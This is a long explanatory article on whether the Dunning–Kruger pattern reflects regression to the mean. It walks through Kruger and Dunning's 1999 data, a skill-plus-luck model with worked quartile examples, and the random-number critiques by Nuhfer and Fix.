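# Regression to the mean in plots of performance against self-estimates: how to tell an artifact from a real effect

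## What the plot shows and what might explain it

The Dunning–Kruger effect, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, is the tendency of people who do badly on a test to overestimate how well they did, and to misjudge themselves by more than people who do well. The usual evidence is a plot. Researchers give people a test, ask them to guess their results, group them by score, and plot each group's average guess beside its average score. Low scorers seem to overestimate themselves a great deal and high scorers to underestimate themselves a little. Psychologists agree that such plots recur but disagree about the cause, because regression to the mean, a statistical phenomenon, can combine with some ordinary habits of guessing to produce much the same picture even if skilled and unskilled people judge themselves equally well. A separate name, the Dunning–Kruger pattern, is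 therefore useful for the plotted result alone, whatever causes it.

### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, reported four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny they found 30 jokes. Professional comedians had rated the same jokes, and students whose ratings tracked the comedians' more closely counted as better judges of humor. Each student then estimated their own ability to recognize what is funny on a percentile scale from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top).

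To make the plot, Kruger and Dunning ranked the students by test result and divided them into quartiles, four groups of roughly equal size. For each quartile they plotted the average of the students' actual percentiles and the average of the percentiles the students had guessed, with one line for each set of averages. The line of actual percentiles has to climb steeply because the same ranking formed the groups. The line of guesses climbed much less. Students in the bottom quartile stood on average at the 12th percentile and put themselves at the 58th, a gap of 46 points. In the top quartile students placed themselves somewhat too low, so the two lines had crossed.

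The other three studies used tests with definite right answers: 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, 20 questions on English grammar, and 10 logic puzzles in which students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The students estimated the percentile of their general ability, the percentile of their test score, and the number of questions they had answered correctly. The results for the bottom quartiles were as follows.

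| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile, ability | Guessed percentile, test | Correct answers | Guessed correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The top quartiles scored at the 86th, 89th and 90th percentiles in logic, grammar and card puzzles, but guessed that their test scores were at the 68th, 70th and 79th. These groups are small. The bottom quartile in the logic study, which supplies the most quoted numbers, had 11 people.

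Later researchers have found the pattern outside the laboratory. In *Unskilled and unaware* (2024), the bottom quartile on a real university exam averaged 46.8 points but guessed 71.0. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (2025), it mattered whether people estimated their rank or their number of correct answers. The lowest quartile placed itself on average at the 60th percentile, but the median respondent in the whole sample underestimated their number of correct answers by one. Only the guess about rank depends on how well a person thinks everyone else did.

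The line of guesses in the 1999 plots slopes upward, as Yarkoni (2010) pointed out in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*. Low scorers thought they were much better than they were, but they typically did not rate themselves higher than high scorers rated themselves. The plots therefore do not support the popular claim that the least competent people are the most confident. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, report that the familiar internet graph with an early peak of confidence called "Mt. Stupid" is not based on any data.

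### Regression to the mean

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the statistical objection. They wrote that regression "virtually guarantees this result" because people's perceptions of their ability correlate imperfectly with their actual ability. They still thought the size of the overestimation had a psychological cause.

Regression to the mean occurs when a group selected for extreme values on one measure is, on average, less extreme on another. This happens unless the two measures correlate perfectly. "Less extreme" means fewer standard deviations from the population mean.

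Francis Galton found regression to the mean in family records of height. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared 928 adult children with their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Children deviated from the population average of 68¼ inches by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so couples who averaged three inches above the norm had children about two inches above it. Galton thought this happened because a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who taken together are of ordinary height, and their contribution dilutes that of the parents.

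But he also read his table in the other direction, starting from the children, and found that a man three inches above average had a mid-parent only about one inch above it. Dilution by ancestors does not explain that, and a son's height certainly did not affect his parents'. The two fractions differ because a mid-parent is an average of two people, and such averages vary less than individual heights by a factor of the square root of two (about 1.41). In standard units the regression is the same both ways, since two-thirds divided by 1.41 and one-third multiplied by 1.41 both come to 0.47, the correlation between the two heights. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, concludes that this is a point about statistics, not genetics.

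Senn simulates 1,000 people who have their blood pressure measured twice, with no treatment in between. The average is close to 90 on both occasions, and the two readings correlate at just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people have a reading above 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure. On the second, the average for those 285 is more than two points lower. This happens because selecting people by their first reading picks out some whose reading was unusually high for them that day. Other people rise from below the threshold to above it, but a doctor who recalls only the patients with high first readings never sees them. If we instead select people with high second readings, their first readings are lower on average, so the effect does not depend on which reading came first.

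Regression to the mean does not require the passage of time. McIntosh and Della Sala give the example of measuring the height and weight of 100 people. The 25 shortest will not be exactly the 25 lightest, so as a group they must rank higher for weight than for height. No theory of why short people are relatively heavy is needed to explain this. Likewise, if the lowest scorers on a test are not exactly the people with the lowest self-estimates, then as a group they must rank higher on self-estimates than on scores.

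### Skill, luck and the gap

As with blood pressure, we need to distinguish a person's usual level from the result on one day. A performance score, what someone gets on one test on one occasion, consists of skill plus luck. Skill is the average score the person would get over many equivalent tests, which nobody can observe directly. Luck is everything that pushes a particular result above or below that average, such as a fortunate guess or a lapse of attention. The reliability of a test, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance (the usual measure of spread) in people's scores that reflects skill and not luck. If everyone answered every question by flipping a coin, reliability would be 0 and the ranking would be pure chance.

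A self-estimate is a person's guess about their own performance, either absolute (how many questions they got right) or relative (where they rank among others). The gap is the self-estimate minus the performance score, so a positive gap means overestimation. It appears on the plot as the vertical distance between the two lines, and at least four things can produce it.

### Four possible sources of the pattern

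**Luck in the score.** Suppose a student's skill is 12 out of 20. She has a bad day, scores 9 without noticing her slips, and guesses 12. Her gap, the guess minus the score, is +3, although her guess matches her skill. The three lost points both pushed her toward the bottom group and created her gap. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double use of one score "double-dipping", and the luck that enters both steps is the shared error. Unlucky students collect in the bottom quartile and lucky ones in the top, so the bottom shows overestimation and the top underestimation even when everybody knows their own skill perfectly. Grouping the same students by their results on a separate test removes this contribution to the gap without changing their beliefs about themselves.

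**Regressive estimates.** People who are unsure how they did tend to guess near some default, so their self-estimates rise by less than one point for each extra point of skill. This pull toward a common default remains when the guesses are averaged within a quartile, whereas random scatter would average out except near the ends of the scale.

In the 1999 logic study, the bottom and top quartiles gave almost the same estimates of their raw scores, which makes it an extreme case. The bottom quartile guessed an average of 14.2 correct answers and got 9.6, while the top quartile guessed 14.0 and got 16.9. The average guess across all 45 students was 13.3. If every student had guessed 13.3, the gaps between estimated and actual scores would have been +3.7 at the bottom and −3.6 at the top. The real gaps were +4.6 and −2.9, but with 11 people in one group and 13 in the other, the samples are too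 small to conclude much from the difference.

A perfectly reliable test would not remove this pattern. In the comments under his essay, Yarkoni gave Dunning a hypothetical case in which people's guesses depend entirely on a stable trait, how good they think they are in general. Both the guesses and the test could then be perfectly reliable, and people with extreme scores would still give less extreme guesses. So when critics of the effect say "regression to the mean", they can mean either luck in the score or regressive estimates, and correcting for luck does not remove the regressive estimates.

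**General optimism.** In many tasks, people on average rate themselves above their group's average, a tendency psychologists call the better-than-average effect. The average percentile of any group is 50 by definition, but in the 1999 data the students' average guess about their ability was 66 in the humor and logic studies, 71 in grammar and 64 in the card puzzles.

Optimism weakens Kruger and Dunning's argument that regression alone could not explain their results. They argued that regression would make the top quartile err by about as much as the bottom one, whereas the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large. This holds only if guesses regress toward the true average. If every student, good or bad, guesses the 65th percentile, the bottom quartile, which stands near the 12th, overestimates itself by 53 points, and the top quartile, near the 88th, underestimates itself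 by 23. The errors are unequal because the shared guess is above average, even though no student in the example has any insight into their own performance.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to use this explanation to challenge the 1999 paper (Krueger is not the Kruger of that paper). They repeated the study and found that the errors of low and high scorers were no longer asymmetric once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, use the term "noise-plus-bias account" for the explanation that combines uncertain, regressive estimates with a general bias.

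**Poorer insight among the unskilled.** Kruger and Dunning favored this explanation. They wrote that unskilled people "suffer a dual burden" because their lack of skill both makes them perform badly and stops them from seeing it. Their standard example is grammar. Writing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as telling whether a sentence is correct, so someone without that knowledge will make mistakes and fail to notice them. In the later article *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, Dunning and his colleagues described poor performers as "doubly cursed".

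The account doesn't yet explain why the errors go upward, since a person who cannot tell good answers from bad might just as well guess too low. Kruger and Dunning noted that people generally choose the answer that seems most reasonable to them, so someone who fails to notice that an answer is wrong will think it is right and overestimate their score. They explained the top quartile differently, arguing that skilled students judged their own answers well enough but wrongly assumed that their classmates had done equally well. The grammar study fits this explanation, because students in the top quartile ranked themselves too low but did not underestimate how many answers they got right.

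Kruger and Dunning limited their claim to areas such as logic and grammar, where knowing about a thing and being good at it largely coincide. A basketball coach, by contrast, may know exactly how to dunk and also know that he cannot do it. People must also know enough to produce an answer that looks plausible to them, which is why hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. Kruger and Dunning also had students grade one another's tests and trained some of them in logic, so their case did not rest on the plot alone.

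All four sources can operate at once, and the plot shows only their sum. Only luck in the score is purely an artifact of measurement. Regressive estimates and general optimism are facts about people, and they can matter in practice. A student near the bottom of the class who believes he is comfortably above the middle is mistaken, and a teacher who relied on his self-rating would be misled. The dual-burden account is the further claim that skilled and unskilled people differ in insight. If noise and bias explain the whole pattern, the best students are no better at judging their own performance than the worst, and they make the same vague, hopeful guess, which happens to be closer to their scores.

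This distinction is hard to see in much of the literature because "artifact" is used in more than one sense. McIntosh and colleagues, for example, allow that the pattern could still be an artifact after a researcher has accounted for luck in the score, because a single overall guess is a poor measure of insight. Calling the pattern an artifact in this wider sense means that the plot is weak evidence about insight, though low scorers' guesses may still have been inaccurate.

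## Calculating the gap to expect when insight does not differ

We can learn about insight from a gap between self-estimates and scores only if we know how large a gap would appear when skilled and unskilled people judge themselves by the same rule. We can calculate that gap with two short equations, using the reliability of the test, the rate at which self-estimates rise with skill, and the average optimism of the group.

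### The model

Let P be a person's performance score, T their skill and u their luck on the day, so that

P = T + u

Let E be the person's self-estimate, on the same scale as the score:

E = a + bT + v

The number b is how many points estimates rise for each extra point of skill. People with 10 more points of skill guess 10 points higher on average if b is 1, but only 5 points higher if b is 0.5, which makes their estimates regressive. The constant a shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount, so general optimism makes it larger. The last term, v, is scatter in individual guesses that has nothing to do with skill, such as when one person feels modest that day or another rounds up to the nearest ten. Both u and v average zero at every level of skill and are unrelated to each other.

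Equal insight here means that a, b and the spread of v are the same for everybody. If the dual-burden account is right, at least one of them must change with skill.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) set out a model of this kind in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*. They define overconfidence as self-assessed skill minus actual skill, and point out that the gap researchers plot is overconfidence minus luck. This luck is the shared error.

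The effect of luck depends on how large it is relative to the differences between people. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) uses the same equation for exam scores. In its model, the difference between one student's scores on two sittings in an ordinary year has a standard deviation of about 9.9 points. That difference includes the luck of both sittings, so the luck in a single sitting has a standard deviation of about 7. In a class whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, luck of that size would make up 49 of the 100 units of variance, and reliability would be 0.51. In a more mixed class with a standard deviation of 20, reliability would be 0.88. Reliability depends on the group as well as the test, so a figure from one group may be wrong for another.

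### The slope of the gap

Suppose we plot every person separately, with scores on the horizontal axis and self-estimates on the vertical, and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of E and P (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of P. Skill is the only thing the two quantities share, since a is a constant and u and v are independent. Their covariance is therefore b times the variance of T. Dividing by the variance of P gives

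slope of E on P = b × Var(T) / Var(P) = b × reliability

An extra point of score raises the average estimate by this amount and the score itself by exactly 1. The gap is the estimate minus the score, so

slope of the gap on P = b × reliability − 1

A quartile's average gap equals the whole group's average gap plus this slope times the difference between the quartile's average score and the overall average. Feld and colleagues give an example where b is 1 and reliability is 0.5. The slope is then −0.5, so each extra point of score goes with half a point less overestimation, even though skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

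The first formula also applies outside self-assessment. Epidemiologists call the same flattening regression dilution, and *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula for a health outcome plotted against an exposure measured with error. The observed slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the exposure measurement.

We can also split the slope of the gap into two parts:

b × reliability − 1 = (b − 1) − b × (1 − reliability)

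The first part, b − 1, is the real relationship between skill and overconfidence. The second is the bias from luck in the score, which Feld and colleagues derive. This bias is proportional to b, so it is smaller when estimates are more regressive. With a reliability of 0.8, luck makes the slope steeper by 0.2 if b is 1, by 0.1 if b is 0.5, and not at all if b is 0. If the slope barely changes after a researcher corrects for luck, this doesn't count against the noise-plus-bias account, because very regressive estimates would produce the same result.

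### A worked example in four stages

Suppose a test has an average score of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. The variance of the scores is 100, of which 80 comes from skill and 20 from luck. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the bottom quartile averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, which is a score of 37.3. The top quartile averages the same distance above the mean, which is 62.7.

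| | Bottom quartile | Second quartile | Third quartile | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.3 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Gap if people know their skill exactly | +2.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Gap after adding noise to the estimates | +2.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Gap after also setting b to 0.5 | +7.6 | +1.9 | −1.9 | −7.6 |
| Gap after also adding 8 points of optimism | +15.6 | +9.9 | +6.1 | +0.4 |

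In the first stage, everyone knows their own skill exactly and gives it as their estimate, so a is 0, b is 1 and v is always 0. The bottom quartile scored 12.7 points below average, but only 80% of that distance reflects skill. Its members' skill and estimates both average 39.8, but bad luck lowered their scores by an average of 2.5 points, so they seem to overestimate themselves by that amount on the plot. Good luck raised the top quartile's scores by the same amount, so its members seem to underestimate themselves.

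In the second stage, the estimates vary at random around each person's skill, with a variance of 80. People now commonly misjudge themselves by about 9 points in either direction. The averages don't change, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each quartile.

In the third stage b falls to 0.5, and a rises to 25 to keep the average guess at 50. The bottom quartile's skill is 10.2 points below average, so its members now place themselves only 5.1 points below average, at 44.9, and the gap grows to +7.6.

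People who guess like this may be making good use of poor evidence. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, give the example of someone who has never played darts. Before his first throw, his best guess is that he is average among beginners. Three misses are weak evidence that he is worse than that, so he should lower his guess only a little. He should conclude that he is really poor only after a hundred bad throws. Until then, his guess lies somewhere between the average and the truth. If half the variance in people's evidence about their own skill were noise, the guess with the smallest expected squared error would move halfway from the average toward what the evidence suggested. That gives a b of 0.5 without any irrationality, although these guesses would scatter less than those in our example.

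The fourth stage adds 8 points to everyone's guess. The bottom quartile now guesses 52.9 and scores 37.3, an overestimate of 15.6 points. The top quartile guesses 63.1 and scores 62.7, an overestimate of 0.4 points. This is the familiar lopsided plot. The gap between guess and score reaches zero at a score of 63.3.

The finished estimates have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 10, since skill contributes 20 to their variance (0.5 squared times 80) and noise contributes 80. They correlate 0.4 with the scores. Because the noise makes up for the spread lost when b fell, the estimates are as spread out as the scores, and a researcher who looked only at their distribution would see no sign that they were regressive.

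Low scorers would look like worse judges on other measures too. About 95% of the bottom quartile overestimate themselves, compared with about half of the top quartile. The typical error (the square root of the average squared gap) is about 18 points at the bottom and 10 at the top. These differences arise even though everyone followed the same rule, because the shared optimism adds to the pull toward the average for people with low skill and happens to cancel it for people with high skill.

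The ratio between the errors at the two ends is therefore a poor guide to their cause, although Kruger and Dunning took the larger errors at the bottom as evidence against regression. In our example the ratio is about 40 to 1. If optimism were 4 points instead of 8, the end gaps would be +11.6 and −3.6, a ratio of about 3 to 1. With no optimism, they would be equal in size.

### Error about the score and error about skill

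In the first stage of the example, the low scorers overestimate their scores by 2.5 points but are right about their skill. If they took another test of the same kind, they would on average get the score they had guessed.

Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, wrote that even if regression produces the whole pattern, it is still worth knowing that people with low ability overestimate it. A commenter replied that if the cause is measurement error, the test has underestimated their ability and they have not overestimated it. The commenter is right about the first two stages. From the third stage on, Gelman is also right, because the bottom quartile has an average skill of 39.8 but estimates it at 44.9, and at 52.9 once optimism is added. Those are real errors about skill, though they don't come from any special lack of insight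 among the unskilled.

Ulrich Schimmack thinks researchers have spent too much effort on the unreliability of scores (*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, Replication Index). He points out that a student who answered 60% of the questions correctly did answer 60% correctly, whatever the test implies about the student's ability. If the researcher asked only about this test, the score has no measurement error. He argues that critics of the effect made two separate points, one about unreliable scores and one about imperfect correlation, and that Dunning and his colleagues answered only the first.

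The model supports Schimmack in treating these as separate explanations. But luck can still matter when people estimate their result on one particular test. Someone who can't tell which of her blind guesses were right has to base her estimate on how well she usually does, so the gap between her estimate and her score will include her luck. That gap is real, but it would be a mistake to read it as a lack of self-knowledge.

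### Why noise in the estimates is different

Noise in the score opens a gap at both ends, but noise in the estimates does not, because the researcher groups people by score. This puts more unlucky people in the bottom quartile and more lucky people in the top one. It doesn't sort people by whether they guessed too high or too low, so the noise in their estimates averages zero in every quartile. If the researcher grouped people by self-estimate instead, noise in the estimates would open the gap and noise in the score would average out.

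Writers on the subject often blur this distinction. Gelman says that a plot of predicted against actual scores will have a slope below 1 "just from natural variation". Random variation in the actual scores does have this effect, but random variation in the predictions does not change the slope. Greenberg and Cobeta found in a simulation that even very noisy estimates left the line practically unchanged. McIntosh and colleagues write that measuring skill on a separate set of trials does not remove regressive biases "related to noise in the self-estimates". This is correct if "noise" means uncertainty that makes people fall back on a default guess, which lowers b, but not if it means pure scatter.

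The position changes when a researcher standardizes the data, which means expressing each score and each estimate as a number of standard deviations above or below its own average. For any two variables, the slope of the fitted line is their correlation, r, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. After standardization both standard deviations are 1, so the line of estimates has a slope of r and

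slope of the standardized gap = r − 1

Noise in the estimates lowers r, so it now flattens the line. In the first stage of the example, estimates correlate 0.89 with scores. In the second stage, the added noise raises the standard deviation of the estimates from 8.9 to 12.6 and lowers the correlation to 0.63. The slope in raw points is 0.8 in both stages, but the standardized gaps at the two ends grow from 0.13 to 0.47 standard deviations because standardizing divides the same differences between the quartiles' average estimates by a larger standard deviation.

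Ranking has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher collects guesses in points and then ranks them, so that each person has one percentile for their score and another for their guess. The bottom quartile by score averages the 12.5th percentile in score. Its guesses would average about the 17th percentile in the first stage and the 27th in the second, although its average guess in points is the same in both. None of this applies when people estimate their own percentile directly, because those answers are already raw estimates on the percentile scale, and scatter in them averages out except near the ends.

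Standardizing also removes general optimism from the data, because it sets both averages to zero. The gaps at the two ends are then equal and opposite, and they disappear only if the correlation is perfect. No real set of self-estimates correlates perfectly with performance, so anyone who plots standardized data will find apparent overestimation among the lowest performers.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, observe that people often confuse an imperfect correlation with a slope below 1. If everyone's estimate is exactly 25 plus half their score, the correlation is perfect, but the slope is 0.5 and the bottom quartile overestimates itself by 6.4 points. If everyone's estimate is instead their score plus random scatter, the correlation is imperfect, but the slope is 1 and no quartile has an average gap. Magnus and Peresetsky reserve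 the term "regression to the mean" for a raw slope between 0 and 1, which covers only the first case, whereas the definition in standard units, which goes back to Galton's correlation, covers only the second. People who disagree about whether regression explains a plot may therefore be using different definitions.

The choice of units can make a large difference. Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their exam grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks before the exam. Among the 67 students they analyzed, the standard deviation was 2.01 for grades and 0.86 for predictions. The gap fell by 0.77 points for each extra point of grade, so predictions rose by 0.23. These figures give a correlation of 0.54 between predictions and grades, and a slope of −0.46 for the standardized gap. Both slopes are correct, but the raw one is steeper because the students'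 predictions varied much less than their grades.

Some papers report the correlation between the gap and the score. In the example, it weakens from −0.45 in the first stage to −0.20 in the second, because scatter in the estimates makes individual gaps more varied without changing the slope of the line. By the fourth stage it is −0.55. Under the model, we should therefore expect a moderately strong negative correlation between score and gap even when insight does not differ.

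### Percentile guesses that ignore performance

In the earlier example where every student guesses the 65th percentile, b is 0, the slope of the gap is −1, and the reliability of the test makes no difference. The gaps are +52.5, +27.5, +2.5 and −22.5 from the bottom quartile to the top. The guesses can vary by any amount and still produce these gaps, as long as they average 65 in each quartile.

Real results can come close to this. Greenberg and Cobeta gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked how many out of 100 people of their own age and gender they would outperform. The bottom quartile put itself at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quartile at the 70th. If we take the quartiles' actual positions as 12.5 and 87.5, the gaps are about +50 and −18. Estimates rose by only 0.09 of a percentile for each percentile of performance.

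The same calculation works for Kruger and Dunning's plots. In the logic study, guesses about test scores rose by 6 percentile points from the bottom quartile to the top while actual standing rose by 74, so the slope was 0.08. It was 0.11 for grammar and 0.34 for the card puzzles. Under the model, each slope is approximately b times reliability.

This lets us test whether luck in the score was the only cause. If people had known their skill exactly, b would have been 1, and the reliability of the three tests would have had to be about 0.08, 0.11 and 0.34. Some tests in this literature are very unreliable. Feld and colleagues report that in Krueger and Mueller's replication, scores on two versions of a test correlated at 0.17 for difficult material and 0.56 for easy material. Even so, reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.11 would mean that the logic and grammar tests measured almost nothing but luck.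 More likely, the students' guesses were strongly regressive, although the slopes are only rough estimates with groups this small.

A nearly flat line is also weak evidence of who has insight. It shows that average guesses hardly change with performance anywhere on the scale, in the top quartile as well as the bottom one.

### When the model predicts no gap

In raw points, the slope of the gap is zero when b multiplied by reliability equals 1. The simplest case is a perfectly reliable test taken by people whose estimates rise point for point with skill. If they are also free of general optimism, the average gap in every quartile is zero, however much individual guesses scatter. The slope can also be zero when people exaggerate the differences between them. With a reliability of 0.8, a b of 1.25 would exactly cancel the effect of luck and produce the same average gap in every quartile. The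 absence of a gap therefore doesn't prove that people know their own skill.

There would also be no gap if people knew how much luck had affected their scores and took full account of it in their estimates. Grouping people by a separate test removes the tilt if b is 1, even when both tests are noisy, but some of the tilt remains if b is below 1.

### When the model fails

The formulas assume that luck in the score has nothing to do with scatter in the estimates. If the two are correlated, we have to add a term:

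slope of E on P = b × reliability + Cov(u, v) / Var(P)

This matters most when people estimate their results after the test, as they did in 1999. Feld and colleagues divide luck into the part a student knows about and the part they don't. After an exam, students probably know whether the questions matched what they had revised, but not which of their multiple-choice guesses were correct. Known luck moves the score and the estimate in the same direction, so the two errors are positively correlated and the gap shrinks. If students in the first stage of our example knew about half of their luck (10 of the 20 units of variance), the gaps at the ends would be 1.3 points instead of 2.5.

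When estimates are regressive, luck that students know about can hide part of a real relationship between skill and overconfidence. In the third stage, overconfidence falls by 0.5 for each point of skill. If students knew all their luck and counted it in full, the plotted gap would fall by only 0.4 for each point of score. Feld and colleagues conclude that when students know some of their luck and estimates really are regressive, the bias can be in either direction. If overconfidence has no relation to skill, any luck that stays unknown still makes the gap slope downward.

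The correlation could also be negative. Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer might lower the scores of people who fall for them while making those people more confident. Scores would then go down as estimates went up, and the gap would be steeper than b and reliability imply. If the covariance in the fourth stage were −10, the end gaps would change from +15.6 and +0.4 to +16.9 and −0.9. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning meant by people who do not notice their own mistakes, so a gap that clearly exceeds the model's prediction deserves attention. But it might come from the choice of questions rather than a general lack of insight among the unskilled.

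Another assumption is that errors have the same spread at every level of skill. On a multiple-choice test, people who know less guess more often, so their scores contain more luck. On a test of 50 questions with four options each, the score of someone who knows 10 answers and guesses the other 40 has twice as much variance from guessing as the score of someone who knows 30 and guesses 20. The relationship between scores and skill is then not a straight line, and the gaps at the two ends can differ in size even without general optimism.

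If unskilled people's guesses about themselves are scattered much more widely around the same line, their insight is poorer, as the dual-burden account claims. But the scatter still averages zero within each quartile, so the plot of averages looks the same as before. The usual plot can therefore miss a real difference in insight of this kind, and it can also show a large gap when insight does not differ.

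Finally, the equations put no limits on scores and estimates, but real scales have a minimum and a maximum. A student who scores 97 out of 100 can guess at most 3 points too high but can guess much further too low. Random errors that would cancel out in the middle of the scale therefore don't cancel out near its ends. They pull the average guess toward the middle, which bends the line.

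## What random-number simulations prove

A researcher can simulate a population instead of calculating the expected gap, giving each simulated person a score and a self-estimate and then drawing the usual plot. Several writers have done this with random numbers, got a plot much like Kruger and Dunning's, and concluded that the effect is not real. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what kind of people the random numbers represent.

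### Plots made from random numbers

The best-known simulations are by Edward Nuhfer, a retired geology professor, and his co-workers. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (2016), he, Cogan and colleagues used random numbers to find out which kinds of graph make noise look like a finding. They warned against line charts of quartile averages and against plots of the gap between self-assessment and score against the score. They preferred a scatterplot of each person's self-assessment against their score.

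*Debunking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, an article in The Conversation by Nuhfer's co-author Eric Gaze, describes the basic simulation. Gaze's team created 1,154 fictional people, gave each a random test score and a random self-assessed rank from 1 to 100, and divided them into quarters by score. On average, people in the bottom quarter outscored only 12.5% of the group but ranked themselves at 50, so random numbers alone produced an overestimate of 37.5 points.

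In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, a McGill University article, the science writer Jonathan Jarry argues that random noise should not be able to reproduce an effect that really belongs to human psychology. Suppose people tend to call heads in coin tosses. A computer that calls at random has no such preference, so we can detect the human bias by comparing their calls with the computer's.

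That comparison works because an unbiased person would make random calls, whereas people would give random self-estimates if they had no idea how they had done. Suppose students take a multiple-choice exam in a language none of them has learned. A computer choosing answers at random would get the same results, but nobody would say that the students' ignorance was an artifact.

In the simulated population, low scorers do overestimate how well they did. Someone who ranks at the 12th percentile and guesses the 50th is wrong by 38 percentile points. High scorers' guesses are just as random, though, so the two groups don't differ in insight. The simulation therefore shows that the plot alone does not establish the dual-burden account, but it gives no reason to doubt that real low scorers overestimate themselves.

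Jarry also reports an argument from the psychologist Patrick McKnight, who repeated the simulation. Measurement error normally makes a true effect look smaller, but in McKnight's simulation more error made the pattern stronger, and he knows of no genuine finding that behaves this way. However, the usual rule is that noise weakens relationships between variables, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern is itself a weak relationship between estimates and scores. More noise can therefore make the pattern easier to see. McKnight's result is a good reason to measure the noise, but it doesn't show how much of a gap in real data comes from noise.

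### Subtracting a variable and plotting the result against it

In April 2022 Blair Fix made a related argument in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a post on his economics blog, Economics from the Top Down. He calls the test score x and the self-assessment y. Readers of the plot look at how the distance between the lines, y − x, changes with x. Fix says this partly correlates x with itself, because x is on both sides of the comparison. He calls this "autocorrelation", a word statisticians normally use for the correlation of a series with its own earlier values.

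In one simulation of 1,000 people, x and y were unrelated. The scatterplot of y against x showed no trend, but y − x fell steeply as x rose.

The algebra is short:

Cov(y − x, x) = Cov(y, x) − Var(x)

Fix is right that the last term is always there. In his data the first term is zero, so the slope of the gap is −1. In other data the first term can be large enough to cancel the second. If x and y have the same spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between y − x and x is

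−√((1 − r) / 2)

This is −0.71 when r is 0, as in Fix's simulation. It is −0.45 when r is 0.6, and zero when r is 1.

An anonymous commenter made the same point without algebra in Daily Nous' *Dunning-Kruger Discussion* (2022), a thread on a philosophy blog. If everyone's estimate matched their skill, the commenter wrote, there would be no Dunning–Kruger effect, so the subtraction alone cannot create one. Fix got his slope because he made estimates and scores unrelated, and we can only find out whether that is true of real people by testing them. Fix says of his imaginary participants that "people of all abilities are equally terrible at predicting their skill". If a survey of real people found that, it would be a remarkable discovery about self-knowledge.

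The commenter added that the negative slope doesn't show whether people overestimate themselves in general. If we lowered everyone's guess by 30 points, the slope would stay the same but most people would underestimate themselves. Joe Rachiele, another commenter, pointed out that random data lack the lopsidedness of the real plot. The errors in Fix's top and bottom quartiles are about the same size because his data contain no general tendency to overestimate.

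Some of Fix's criticism is correct. A correlation between the gap and the score adds nothing to the scatterplot of estimates against scores, although it often looks more impressive. Zero is also a poor benchmark for this correlation, because luck in the score makes it negative even when everyone knows their own skill. That negative correlation is a true artifact, since the same luck enters both the gap and the score. But we can't use Fix's simulation to estimate the size of the artifact, because he didn't divide his scores into skill and luck.

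### The science-literacy data

Fix's other evidence comes from real people. *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) reports on a study of 1,154 people, from first-year students to professors. Participants rated their ability to answer each of 25 questions testing their understanding of scientific reasoning, then took the test. Reliability was 0.84 for the test and 0.93 for the ratings.

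The ratings and scores correlated at 0.60, and about two-thirds of the participants rated themselves within 15 points of their score. Two unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 come that close only about 28% of the time. Nuhfer and his colleagues therefore rejected the idea that self-assessment is random noise. Critics of Kruger and Dunning cite the team's simulated random population, but it describes the team's own participants poorly.

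When the researchers grouped these participants by score, they got the familiar crossed lines. When they grouped them by academic rank, the lines almost coincided. The 448 first- and second-year students overestimated themselves by an average of 2.1 points, and the 69 professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. This is better evidence than the random numbers, because luck on the test doesn't affect a person's academic rank. The professors were much better at the test (74% of them reached the top quartile, compared with 11% of the beginners), so average ratings must have risen nearly as fast as average scores from one rank to the next.

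Nuhfer and his colleagues also replaced the real data in this second plot with random numbers, and again the average gap was close to zero at every rank. If we dismissed every pattern that random numbers can reproduce, we would have to dismiss this finding too, even though the real professors outscored the real beginners and the random "professors" did no better than anyone else.

The result has limits. Academic rank is a crude measure of skill, and 39% of the bottom quartile were older undergraduates or graduate students. Professors also know their rank, which gives them a clue to their standing that most people don't have. Rating oneself on 25 specific questions is quite different from guessing one's percentile, so the study doesn't show how accurately these people would have answered Kruger and Dunning's question.

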